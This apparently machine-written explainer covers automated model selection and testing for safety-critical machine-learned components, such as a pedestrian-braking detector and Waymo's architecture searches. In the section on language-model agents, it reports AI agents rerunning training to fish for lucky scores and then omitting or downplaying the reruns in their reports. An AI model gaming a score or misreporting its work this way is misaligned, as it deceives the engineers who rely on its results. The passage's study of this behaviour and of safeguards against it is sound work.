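# AutoML, fault injection and test automation for machine-learned components in safety-critical systems

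## Safety-critical systems and the life of a machine-learned component

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Car brakes, flight controls, railway signals and industrial robots are examples. Engineers have traditionally built the software for such systems by writing rules and checking that the code follows them. Many newer systems also contain a machine-learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data rather than from written rules. Camera systems that recognise pedestrians are a common example.

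Engineers automate much of the repetitive work of building and checking such a component. AutoML (automated machine learning) is software that searches for the model with the best score. Fault injection means breaking something on purpose, for instance by flipping a bit in a computer's memory, to see how the system responds. Test automation covers programs that write tests, evaluate the outcomes and sort the results. These methods clearly save labour, but it is harder to say how much anyone can learn about safety from them. The answer depends on ideas from safety engineering that are older than machine learning.

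### A pedestrian detector that triggers the brakes

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system for cars. A neural network detects pedestrians in images from a forward-facing camera, and if the car is about to hit someone, the system brakes without waiting for the driver. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever putting it in a real vehicle.

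SMIRK takes its input from a radar and a camera. When the radar detects an object, conventional software calculates the time to collision, assuming that the car and the object both keep their speed and direction. If that time is under four seconds, the latest camera image goes to the pedestrian detector, a neural network called YOLOv5s with about 7.5 million adjustable parameters. The detector draws a box around any pedestrian it finds and gives a confidence score. An anomaly detector, also a neural network, then measures how far the image differs from the training images, and a set of hand-written rules rejects physically impossible detections, such as a flying pedestrian. If the detection passes both checks, SMIRK sends a signal to brake at full power.

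In its hazard analysis, the team found two dangerous errors that SMIRK can make. It can miss a pedestrian and fail to brake, which may well kill someone, although the driver can still brake. It can also brake hard for something that is not a pedestrian, such as a traffic cone. The team calls this ghost braking. It can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance of counteracting it.

Reducing false detections tends to increase missed pedestrians, and vice versa. In a test on 158,066 simulated images of scenes within 80 metres, the anomaly detector cut false detections from 330 to 23 but raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian from 210 to 2,972. Borg and colleagues count among their main lessons that the whole project team has to agree on the formula that ranks candidate models, because it sets the relative weight of misses and false alarms.

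### Integrity levels and the billion-hour target

Safety standards grade functions by how much safety depends on them. The general industrial standard uses Safety Integrity Levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4. The car industry has its own version, ASIL A to ASIL D, and aviation has Design Assurance Levels, from DAL E up to DAL A. A higher level means stricter development methods and a lower tolerable rate of dangerous failure. *Concepts and Requirements* (Lundteigen and Rausand) gives the rates for the industrial levels, which convert into running time as follows.

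| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure in roughly |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

For the most critical systems, the target is about one dangerous failure in a billion hours. No single machine runs that long, but a fleet of a million cars that each drive 300 hours a year reaches a billion hours in a little over three years. The FAA's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) expresses a similar idea without a number, defining an "extremely improbable" failure as one that nobody expects to happen during the total operating life of all aeroplanes of a given type.

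*Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*, a 2023 survey by Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues, points out that 99% accuracy is considered excellent for a general AI product but implies an error rate several orders of magnitude too high for a safety-critical system. The comparison is rough, because accuracy is measured per image and the safety target per hour. SMIRK's camera supplies ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, so a detector with 99% accuracy would be wrong 360 times an hour. Most of those errors would do no harm, because the road was clear or the next image corrected the mistake. But if just one error in a million led to a dangerous failure, the car would still fail dangerously about once every 2,800 hours.

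SMIRK's own requirements are looser than 99%, allowing the detector to miss pedestrians within 50 metres in up to 7% of images. However, the detector has several chances to detect each pedestrian, and another requirement limits repeated misses. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it must miss the pedestrian no more than once.

### Random and systematic faults

The failure rates in the table apply to random hardware failures. The International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia describes these as physical faults that occur randomly in time, for example through wear. Bit flips in memory are another example. Systematic faults are mistakes that people or tools introduce into the requirements, data, design or code. They cause a failure in any copy of the product whenever a particular combination of inputs or conditions occurs.

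Hardware faults and systematic faults need different remedies. A second computer protects against a flipped bit in the first, but not against a gap in the training data if both run the same model, since both will fail to detect the same child. Engineers can estimate how often hardware breaks, but they rely mainly on disciplined development methods to control systematic faults, which make up most of what can go wrong with a machine-learned component.

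Safety engineers also separate a fault from its consequences. The fault is the cause, the error is the wrong internal state it produces, and the failure is the wrong behaviour visible from outside. In the pedestrian detector, a flipped bit in one of the network's stored numbers is a fault, the resulting confidence score is an error if it is too low, and the car not braking as a result is a failure. A fault does not always lead to a failure. The flipped bit may be in a number that hardly affects the result, or the score may drop a little and still clear the threshold. A failure in one part can also act as a fault in the next, as when a broken radar feeds a wrong distance to working software.

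### From data to deployment

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) divides the life of a machine-learned component into four stages, and much later work follows this scheme.

Data management comes first. Engineers collect examples, label them, clean them and add artificial ones where real ones are too rare or too dangerous to gather. Model training, which Ashmore and colleagues call model learning, comes next. Engineers pick a type of model and a loss function, a formula that scores how wrong the model's answers are. A training program then adjusts the numbers inside the model, step by step, to reduce the loss on the examples. Engineers must also choose hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training starts, such as the learning rate or the number of layers.

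In model verification, engineers collect evidence that the model meets its requirements on inputs not used in training. Mathematical proof would be the strongest evidence, but Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues found in 2023 that it worked only for networks of moderate size, such as one with 300 nodes. Most of the evidence therefore comes from tests. If the model fails them, engineers return to the data or the training. Once it passes, they move to deployment, where they combine the model with conventional software, monitor it in operation and update it from time to time.

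A model can do very well on its training examples by fitting their quirks, but do badly on anything new. This is called overfitting, and it is why engineers divide their data into three sets. The training program learns from the training set. Developers use the validation set to choose between models and settings, and the test set only to measure the model they chose. The word "validation" causes confusion because in software engineering, as Ashmore and colleagues note, it means an independent assessment of whether a system meets its users' needs, while in machine learning it means a routine check by the developers themselves.

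SMIRK's developers used about 80% of their development data for training and the rest for validation. They kept all images from the same video sequence in the same set, because neighbouring frames are almost identical and splitting them would have inflated the validation score. They used 27,843 validation images to set the confidence score above which the detector reports a pedestrian. They also had two test sets, one for their own use and one, the verification data, for engineers at another company who had not helped build the model.

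Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, explain that developers should know nothing about the verification data, because a developer who learns of a particular failure can train the model to avoid that one example without fixing the wider weakness. SMIRK's team also divided the simulator's pedestrian figures between the sets, so that the only child figure appeared only in the verification data. The detector, with its anomaly check, still found the child in 99.4% of images within 80 metres. This is decent evidence that it can detect a new figure, but only one drawn by the same simulator against the same green fields.

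### Data in place of a specification

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules and a reviewer can read them. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) explain in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* that when training derives the rules from examples instead, the specification has to cover the data and the learning process as well as the code.

SMIRK uses the published YOLOv5 architecture unmodified. A reviewer could read every line of the code and find nothing about what a child looks like or how a child differs from a traffic cone. The same code would detect forklifts if it were trained on pictures of them. Code review still catches programming mistakes, but Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues observe that it matters less when the logic is in the training data.

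Reviewers can examine the data instead, if someone has specified what the data should contain. Hawkins and colleagues call for requirements on four properties: relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Under SMIRK's accuracy requirements, for instance, the box marking a pedestrian in a training image may be at most 10% larger than necessary. Completeness is much harder to specify. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a system that recognises 43 kinds of road sign. Combining these with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction gives 16,856 cases to cover, and real roads vary in many more ways. Rare events such as accidents and near-accidents are a particular problem because the data contain few examples of them, and they are the cases in which the component most needs to be right.

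### The assurance case

Assurance is justified confidence that a system meets its safety requirements. An assurance case, which engineers often call a safety case when it concerns safety, sets out the grounds for that confidence. Hawkins and colleagues adopt a common definition that begins with "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim being made.

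SMIRK's detector is claimed to miss a pedestrian in no more than 7% of images within 50 metres. In a test on the verification data, it missed pedestrians in 2,927 of 92,592 images, or 3.2%. Using this result to support the claim depends on the images covering the conditions in which the system will operate, on the labels being correct, and on the developers never having used those images. If any of this is untrue, the 3.2% is weak evidence, however many images were tested. SMIRK's operating conditions are deliberately limited to a rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, its assurance case draws on 34 separate items, from data sets to test logs.

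Setting everything out also lets outsiders check it. The requirement on repeated misses allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image sequences, but Borg and colleagues apply a limit of 3% when they report their results. With the anomaly detector running, SMIRK had repeated misses in 2.3% of sequences in the verification data, which is within the 3% limit but above the 1% allowed by the requirement.

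### Where automation enters

A safety project can use AI in the product or in the process of building it. Mistakes by AI in the product, such as the pedestrian detector, can hurt people directly. Engineers can also use AI during development, for example to search for a good detector or to generate tests for one. These tools do not run in the car, but they can cause harm indirectly by producing a bad component or failing to catch one, so safety standards set conditions for them too. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues add another category for components that keep learning after deployment. These fall outside the safety standards unless there are firm limits on what they can learn.

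The survey also sorts process techniques by lifecycle stage. Under model verification, it lists test definition (deciding which situations to test), test classification (sorting scenarios into types) and fault injection. The list covers only techniques that themselves use AI, and its fault-injection entry is a single method that uses Bayesian statistics to find faults worth injecting. Many fault-injection techniques don't need AI, and many of these concern the computer that runs the deployed model, where random bit flips occur.

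AutoML is part of model training, on which Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues found far less research than on verification. AutoML had produced perception models for self-driving cars that were faster and more accurate than those built by experienced engineers, but safety standards had no requirements for its use, and hardly anyone had studied how to keep it from introducing systematic faults.

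## How automated model selection works

Before training a pedestrian detector, an engineer has to choose the learning rate, the number of layers, the size of the input images and perhaps a dozen other settings. AutoML treats this choice as an optimisation problem. A program proposes a combination of settings, trains a model with it, measures the model's error on validation data and tries another combination.

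### The search problem

Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, write the problem roughly like this:

minimise f(λ) = M(h, V) over all λ in Λ, where h = A(D, λ)

Here λ is one complete choice of hyperparameters, and Λ is the search space, the set of all choices the engineers allow. The learning algorithm A takes the training data D and returns a model h. M measures the model's error on the validation set V, for example as the share of pedestrians it misses.

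Each evaluation of f requires a training run. For a standard image classifier on a small data set, one run takes more than two hours on a rented cloud machine, and large models take days. f usually has no usable formula, so the program can only try settings and compare the results. In practice, engineers stop when the budget runs out and accept a reasonably good setting.

The search scores candidate hyperparameter settings on the validation data rather than the training data. Many hyperparameters limit how closely the model can fit the training data, so a program that minimised error on those data would always pick the loosest limit. The search reserves the test set for the selected candidate, whose validation score tends to overstate its performance.

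Training and search can also use different measures of error. *Hyperparameter Optimization* (Bischl, Binder and colleagues, 2021) calls these the inner and outer loss. The inner loss usually has to be smooth, so that the training program can compute which small adjustments will reduce it. The outer loss only has to produce a number at the end of a run. For example, a count of missed pedestrians is hard to train on directly but works well as an outer loss.

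### Settings, algorithms and architectures

In hyperparameter optimisation, engineers fix the learning algorithm and search only over its settings. They can also let the program choose the algorithm along with its settings. The search then treats the algorithm as another setting, on which others depend. For example, the program must choose a number of layers if it picks a neural network, but a maximum depth if it picks a decision tree. Bischl and colleagues call these dependent settings conditional hyperparameters.

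Comparing algorithms fairly requires tuning all of them. Franceschi and colleagues describe an experiment in classifying product reviews as positive or negative. A carefully tuned simple linear model reached 91.56% accuracy, while two neural networks scored 91.58% and 92.22%. This is useful for safety projects because a simple model is easier to analyse, and tuning may remove most of the reason for using a complicated one. However, a linear model can't be expected to find pedestrians in camera images, which is a much harder task than classifying reviews.

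Neural architecture search looks for the structure of the network itself, including its operations, their order and the connections between them. Google Cloud's *About Vertex AI Neural Architecture Search*, the documentation for a commercial search service, reports up to 10²⁰ possible architectures in one search space.

### Random search

The obvious approach is grid search, which tries every combination of a few listed values for each hyperparameter. This quickly takes too much computation. Four values for each of six hyperparameters already require 4,096 training runs.

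Random search draws each combination at random from the allowed ranges. If a fraction p of the search space is good enough, the chance that at least one of K trials lands in it is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If 5% of settings are good enough, 59 random trials give a 95% chance of finding one. The number of trials required depends on the share of good settings, p, and the number of hyperparameters matters only if it affects p. Franceschi and colleagues give an example in which three hyperparameters matter and each has to fall in the right half of its range. Then p is 1/8, and 23 trials are enough for the same 95% chance. With ten such hyperparameters, p falls to 1/1,024 and it takes over 3,000 trials.

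Random search does better than a grid when only a few of the hyperparameters matter. A grid of three learning rates and three image sizes takes nine runs but tests only three learning rates, while nine random trials test nine different learning rates. Random trials can also run at the same time, because none depends on another's result.

### Bayesian optimisation

Unlike random search, Bayesian optimisation uses earlier results, by fitting a surrogate model to them. The surrogate is a statistical model that takes little compute to run. It predicts the score of any untried setting and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. A formula called the acquisition function combines the prediction and the uncertainty into one number for each setting, and the program tries the setting with the best number next.

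Suppose engineers are tuning only the learning rate of the pedestrian detector. Three training runs have given miss rates of 6% at a learning rate of 0.0001, 4% at 0.001 and 9% at 0.1. The surrogate is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings give similar results. Here it also assumes that miss rates vary around 6% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and that results are only loosely related once the learning rates differ by much more than a factor of ten. The acquisition function subtracts twice each prediction's standard deviation from the predicted miss rate to give an optimistic estimate.

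| Untried learning rate | Predicted miss rate | Two standard deviations | Optimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 6.9% | 3.0 | 3.9% |
| 0.0003 | 4.8% | 0.7 | 4.1% |
| 0.003 | 4.5% | 1.4 | 3.1% |
| 0.01 | 6.1% | 2.2 | 3.9% |

The program tries 0.003 next. Its predicted miss rate is worse than the 4% already reached, but the prediction is uncertain enough that the true value could well be lower. The surrogate's prediction for 0.0003, which lies between two settings already tested, is much less uncertain, so a trial there has little chance of beating 4%. If the run at 0.003 gives a miss rate of 3.5%, the program adds that result to the other three, refits the surrogate and repeats the process.

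Bayesian optimisation usually needs far fewer trials than random search. Franceschi and colleagues report that it raised the Go program AlphaGo's win rate against itself from 50% to 66.5%. But each trial builds on earlier ones, so it is harder to run many at once. *Fine, I'll Merge It Myself* (2025), which automates the merging of existing models, notes that Gaussian processes give reliable uncertainty estimates but scale poorly, and that random forests handle large numbers of settings better.

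### Successive halving

Bad settings often give poor results early in training. Successive halving therefore trains many candidates for a short time, drops the worse half, trains the rest for longer, and repeats this until one is left. The table shows a search that starts with 16 pedestrian detectors. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Round | Detectors in training | Epochs completed by each | Epochs of computing in this round |
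|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 4 | 64 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 32 |
| 4 | 2 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 | 1 | 64 | 32 |

The search takes 192 epochs in total. Training all 16 detectors for 64 epochs would take 1,024.

However, successive halving can drop a detector that starts slowly but would have ended up the best. Hyperband, a widely used extension, reduces this risk by running successive halving several times, sometimes with many candidates and short training, sometimes with fewer candidates and longer training. Hyperband picks its candidates at random, but some newer tools, including the one in *Fine, I'll Merge It Myself*, use Bayesian optimisation instead.

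*How evolutionary selection can train more capable self-driving cars* (Chen, 2019) describes the same problem with slow-starting networks at Waymo, a driverless taxi company. Waymo and the AI company DeepMind used population-based training, in which many networks train side by side. Every 15 minutes, the program compared them, replaced the weak ones with copies of stronger ones, and then slightly changed the copies' hyperparameters. This favoured networks that did well early, so the engineers divided the population into groups that competed only internally, which gave slow starters more time to improve.

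### Reinforcement learning and evolution

Architecture search typically runs as a loop. A controller program proposes an architecture, a second program trains and scores it, and the controller uses the score to make its next proposal. *Neural Architecture Search and Beyond*, a set of slides by Zoph, a researcher at Google, describes a controller that works by either reinforcement learning or evolution.

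With reinforcement learning, the controller is a neural network that specifies an architecture one choice at a time, for example by picking a filter size and then a number of channels. The proposed network is then trained, and its accuracy serves as a reward. An update rule adjusts the controller to make choices that lead to high rewards more likely.

In an evolutionary search, the program keeps a population of architectures that it has already trained. It draws a few at random and copies the best of them with one random change, such as an extra layer or a wider filter. It then trains and scores the copy and adds it to the population. A common version, regularised evolution, then removes the oldest member, even if it has the best score, so that one lucky result cannot dominate the search for long.

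Both approaches require a lot of computation. Zoph puts the number of training runs at about 10,000, even with a carefully designed search space. Searching on an easier problem can reduce the computation. *AutoML for large scale image classification and object detection* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) describes a search for good layers on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. Copies of those layers were then stacked into a larger network called NASNet, which reached 82.7% accuracy on the much harder ImageNet data set, 1.2 percentage points above the best published result. NASNet also improved object detection.

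Another option is weight sharing, in which the program trains one large network that contains every candidate as a path through it, so candidates reuse each other's trained weights. Zoph reports savings of 100 to 1,000 times. Google Cloud's service doesn't use weight sharing, and its documentation gives an estimate of about $23,000 for a search of 2,000 short trials followed by full training of the best ten.

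### Waymo's lidar search

In 2019, Waymo's *AutoML* described one of the first uses of architecture search for self-driving cars. The task was to label every point in a lidar scan as part of a car, a pedestrian, a tree and so on. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. Waymo's engineers could spend months designing a network for a new task by hand, and most networks on the car had to respond in under 10 milliseconds.

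Waymo and Google researchers began with the layers that Google had found on CIFAR-10. A program tried hundreds of combinations of these layers on the lidar task. Some of the resulting networks were much faster than the hand-designed ones at similar quality, and others were more accurate at similar speed. The same method worked for two tasks that involved detecting traffic lanes. Waymo put three new networks on its cars.

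The team then searched for new architectures from scratch. Training each candidate on the full task took several days, so they designed a proxy task, a scaled-down version that took hours. They tried several versions before finding one where architectures that did well also tended to do well on the full task. They explored more than 10,000 architectures in two weeks using random search and reinforcement learning. Waymo estimated that the same search on the full task would have taken over a year on a cluster of Google's AI chips.

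Some of the new networks had 20–30% lower latency (the time taken to produce an answer) at the same quality. Others had 8–10% lower error at the same latency.

These are large gains for networks that engineers had already tuned, but they don't show that the cars became safer. Waymo published the overall error rate and not the rate for pedestrians, who make up a small part of most scans. Better labelling of roads and trees could improve the overall figure even if the labelling of pedestrians stayed the same or got worse. The result also depends on how well the proxy task predicts performance on the full task, and the post gives no figure for that.

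### From searching architectures to shrinking large models

Waymo later automated other parts of training. Waymo (2020) described a search for ways to alter lidar training data, for example by shifting a scan or adding pedestrians to it. Training with the altered data was up to ten times more efficient in its use of labelled examples than training without it.

Two years later, Liu, Leng and colleagues (2022), in *LidarNAS*, used regularised evolution to search for lidar detectors at Waymo. They kept a population of 20 architectures, chose each parent as the best of five, and gave each candidate only a tenth of the normal training. Three searches, each covering 100 architectures, took about 80 GPU-days in total, ten times as long as training one detector normally.

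The improvement depended heavily on the starting design. Starting from an older design, the search raised average precision for vehicles, a standard score that combines missed objects and false detections, from 67.6% to 73.2%. Starting from one of the best existing designs, it raised the score for pedestrians only from 77.1% to 77.4%. Liu and colleagues also trained 100 random architectures, which did much worse, so a good human design was still important.

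Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large "foundation model" that is too slow to run in a car. Engineers adapt it to driving, then train a smaller model to reproduce what it does, a process called distillation. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) criticises the older practice of using separate networks for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights, because large numbers of them become impossible to maintain. Waymo now prefers fewer, larger models, with a separate system that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws.

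Neither post mentions architecture search. Waymo may still use it, but the 2019 results concern small specialised networks, which the company has been moving away from. Vanhoucke's Waymo slides, *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, suggest one reason is that once the architecture is good, performance improves with model size and the amount of data.

### Safety requirements in the search

An automated search selects the model with the highest score, and ordinary accuracy is a poor score for a pedestrian detector. For example, four candidate detectors might be tested on 10,000 validation images, 1,000 of which contain a pedestrian. The detector may miss at most 7% of pedestrians, as in SMIRK's requirements. It must also process each image within 100 milliseconds, before the next one arrives.

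| Detector | Accuracy | Missed pedestrians | False alarms | Longest time measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.0% | 80 | 20 | 40 ms |
| B | 98.5% | 20 | 130 | 60 ms |
| C | 98.2% | 30 | 150 | 70 ms |
| D | 97.0% | 10 | 290 | 120 ms |

Detector A has the best accuracy, so a search that ranked the four detectors by accuracy would pick it, but it misses 8% of pedestrians, which is over the limit. Detector D misses the fewest but is too slow. Detector C is worse than B on every measure. A, B and D form a Pareto front, meaning that switching from one to another makes at least one measure worse. Only B and C meet both the miss-rate and speed requirements, and B is the better of the two.

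Engineers can build such requirements into the search as constraints or as extra objectives. A constraint makes the program reject any candidate that misses more than 7% of pedestrians, however well it performs otherwise. If the requirements are extra objectives, the program can either search for the whole Pareto front or optimize a weighted sum of the measures.

Combining objectives into one weighted score is convenient, but it fixes how much of one can be traded for another. The score in *LidarNAS* was average precision in percentage points minus half the latency in milliseconds, so one point of precision was worth two milliseconds. Liu and colleagues chose these weights by experiment and did not tune them much. In the final measurements, the new pedestrian detector gained 0.3 points of precision but took 22.6 milliseconds instead of 21.0. It therefore scores 66.1, while the design it started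 from scores 66.6. The search had relied on shortened training and noisy timings, which may explain why it chose a design that scored lower in the final measurements. An engineer might still prefer the new detector, but this score would not justify the choice.

A limit on missed pedestrians prevents a search from selecting a faster network that misses too many. Chen's experiment at Waymo used this kind of limit. The network proposed boxes around pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and the search tried to reduce false detections while still finding over 99% of these road users. The resulting network had 24% fewer false detections than the hand-tuned one, and Waymo confirmed its performance on a separate test set. This result is stronger evidence than an accuracy score, but it covers only one of several networks and methods that the cars used to detect people.

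Latency is the most common extra goal in published searches. *LC-NAS* (2020), a search method for networks that process point clouds, lets engineers set a target latency for particular hardware and uses a second model to predict how fast each candidate will run. *LidarNAS* reports average latency over ten scenes, but an emergency braking system needs a limit that holds even in the slowest case. Timing a candidate on many images shows only the slowest run observed, so establishing that limit also requires analysis of the software and hardware.

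Engineers could add other safety properties in much the same way. For robustness, they could count the pedestrians each candidate misses in images with fog, noise or glare. Robustness sometimes improves without being a goal. Zoph reports that AutoAugment, an automated search for ways to alter training images, made networks more resistant to all but one of the image corruptions in a standard benchmark. To measure tolerance of hardware faults, a program could flip bits in each candidate and count how often its answer changes. To make formal verification easier, engineers could limit the network's size or the time a proof tool needs. Such a limit would probably rule out detectors as large as SMIRK's.

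Each extra test lengthens every trial. If a robustness check takes an hour, a search with 2,000 trials needs another 2,000 hours of computing. A faster approach is to search on accuracy and latency first and run the slow tests only on a shortlist, but the first stage may eliminate the safest candidate.

Rare cases are also a problem, because a search scores models only on its validation data. If 10 of the 1,000 pedestrians in the example are children, a detector that misses every child but no one else has a miss rate of 1%. Engineers can set a separate limit for children, but with only ten examples, each additional miss raises the children's miss rate by ten percentage points. Google Cloud's documentation recommends against architecture search for data sets with very rare classes.

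### Language-model agents

All of these methods search a space that people define in advance. A language-model agent, which is a language model that can write and run programs, is not confined to such a space. It can rewrite the data preparation, change the loss function or try a different kind of model, then train the model, check the score and revise its code.

Agents do best when the score is quick to compute and hard to dispute. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* gives an example from January 2026, in which an AI system optimised a small graphics-chip program used in AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Its version was over 15% better than the best human one. The engineers who set the task found that it used a similar strategy to the best human versions but carried it out better.

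Open-ended research has gone less well. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, to invent a new way to improve a language model after its initial training. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with a method human researchers had recently published, which neither model had seen.

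On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training. The figure was 15% after Epoch AI corrected for the slowdown and counted only the legitimate part of the method. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, also fell short of the human method, even though it was probably in their training data.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* draws a similar conclusion from two case studies, in which agents tried to answer the central question of an unpublished paper and its original authors graded the result. The agents did all the engineering without help but did not succeed at the open-ended research.

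Inventing a training method is harder than tuning a pedestrian detector, and Owen and Bye accept that AI can already optimise a well-defined score. Their finding about how the agents reported their work is more worrying for a safety project. When progress stalled, both agents repeated almost identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model being trained). Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out.

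An agent tuning the pedestrian detector could do the same by training one design 20 times and submitting the copy that scored highest by chance. A conventional search can also benefit from luck, but it normally records every trial, so a reviewer can see how many attempts it took to get the best score. With an agent, engineers would need to keep that record themselves, in a log the agent cannot edit, and store the test data and scoring program where the agent cannot access them.

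## What the winning model's score shows

The validation score of the model that wins an automated search is usually better than the model's true performance. A candidate can have a low validation error because it is a better model or because it was lucky with the images in the validation set, and choosing the lowest error among many candidates selects for both.

### The best of a thousand noisy scores

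Suppose a search produces 1,000 pedestrian detectors, and each has a true error of 5%, meaning that it would be wrong on 5% of an endless supply of images. The program scores every detector on 2,000 validation images. Each should make about 100 mistakes, but the exact number depends on which images happen to be in the set. The standard error, which measures the typical size of this random variation, is

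√(0.05 × 0.95 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0049, or 0.49 percentage points

If chance affects each detector's score independently, the best of 1,000 scores will typically be about 3.24 standard errors better than the average. This effect, called selection bias, makes the winner appear to have an error of about 5 − 3.24 × 0.49 = 3.4%. On fresh images its error goes back to 5%, because it was no better than the other 999.

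The table gives the winner's apparent error for searches of different sizes, when every candidate's true error is 5%.

| Candidates | 2,000 validation images | 20,000 validation images |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 3.8% | 4.6% |
| 1,000 | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| 10,000 | 3.1% | 4.4% |

Real searches are usually less misleading than this. Candidates differ in true error, so the winner tends to be better than average as well as lucky. They also share one validation set, so some of the luck is common to all of them and doesn't affect which one wins. For example, if the set happens to contain many easy images, all the scores improve together.

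Different models tend to make mistakes on the same images. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, against 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Among 20 candidates from an architecture search on CIFAR-10, the agreement was 97.5%. Two detectors with 5% error and independent mistakes would agree on only 90.5% of images. If the 1,000 detectors in the example agreed on 97.5%, the part of the standard error that differs between them would fall from 0.49 to 0.25 percentage points, and the winner would appear to have an error of about 4.2% instead of 3.4%.

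Selection bias also weakens safety limits that engineers build into a search. Suppose the search rejects any detector that misses more than 7% of 1,000 validation pedestrians. A detector with a true miss rate of 7.5% still has about a 30% chance of passing. If the search tries 20 such detectors, at least one will very probably pass, although this is less certain than if each were tested on different pedestrians.

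### Overtuning and meta-overfitting

A score that is too good does not necessarily mean that the search chose badly. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, define the two problems separately. They call the setting with the lowest validation error so far the incumbent, and write λ*ₜ for the incumbent after t trials. Its validation error is val(λ*ₜ), and its true error on new data is test(λ*ₜ). Then

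meta-overfitting = test(λ*ₜ) − val(λ*ₜ)

overtuning = test(λ*ₜ) − the lowest test(λ*ₛ) among all incumbents so far (s ≤ t)

Meta-overfitting is the gap between the error the search reports and the true error. Overtuning is the true performance lost by replacing an earlier incumbent with one that only looked better. The table shows four successive incumbents in a search for a pedestrian detector.

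| Incumbent | Validation error | True error | Meta-overfitting | Overtuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0% | 6.4% | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.0% | 5.4% | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.2% | 5.0% | 0.8 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.9% | 5.3% | 1.4 | 0.3 |

The third incumbent has a misleading score but is still the best detector so far. Replacing it with the fourth is a mistake, because the fourth has a higher true error. Engineers normally can't see this, because the search shows only the validation column. Researchers estimate the true error with a separate test set.

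Overtuning requires some meta-overfitting, but meta-overfitting can occur without overtuning. If every validation score were too good by the same amount, the ranking would still be correct and the search would still return the best candidate it tested. Schneider and colleagues therefore consider meta-overfitting a side issue for tuning. It is a serious problem for an assurance case if anyone quotes the validation score as the detector's error rate.

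To compare searches, Schneider and colleagues divide overtuning by the largest true improvement that any incumbent made over the first setting tried. In the table this is 0.3 / (6.4 − 5.0), or about 0.21, so the search lost roughly a fifth of what it had gained. A value above 1 means the final choice is worse than the first setting.

### How often searches overtune

Schneider and colleagues applied these definitions to the published records of seven large tuning studies. About 60% of the searches had no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of their gain. In about 10%, the final choice was worse than the first setting.

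These percentages leave out the searches that improved on the first setting by less than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, which made up about 38.5% of the total. One study showed almost no overtuning, while in two others it affected more than half of the searches, and more than 15% ended up worse than they began. A search that ended up worse can have lost very little if there was little to gain in the first place.

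To find out what makes overtuning more likely, Schneider and colleagues analysed 14,400 random searches of 500 settings each, on ten two-class data sets. With 5,000 examples instead of 500, the odds of overtuning fell by nearly half. The method used to score settings also affected the odds. The simplest method, holdout, scores each setting on one fixed validation set. Five-fold cross-validation divides the data into five parts, trains five models that each leave out a different part, and averages their errors on the parts left out. Repeating this five times with different divisions cut the odds by almost 40% compared with holdout.

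Log loss, which takes the model's confidence into account, led to overtuning slightly more often than accuracy did, but the resulting drop in performance was less than half as large. Flexible models led to much more overtuning than a simple linear one. Longer searches also led to more overtuning, though the effect levelled off.

Bayesian optimisation overtuned slightly more often than random search but lost about a quarter less when it did. *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn, 2025) found that Bayesian optimisation produced more misleading scores than random search, but also better models. These results need not conflict, because the paper measured meta-overfitting, and a method can find a better model but estimate its performance less accurately.

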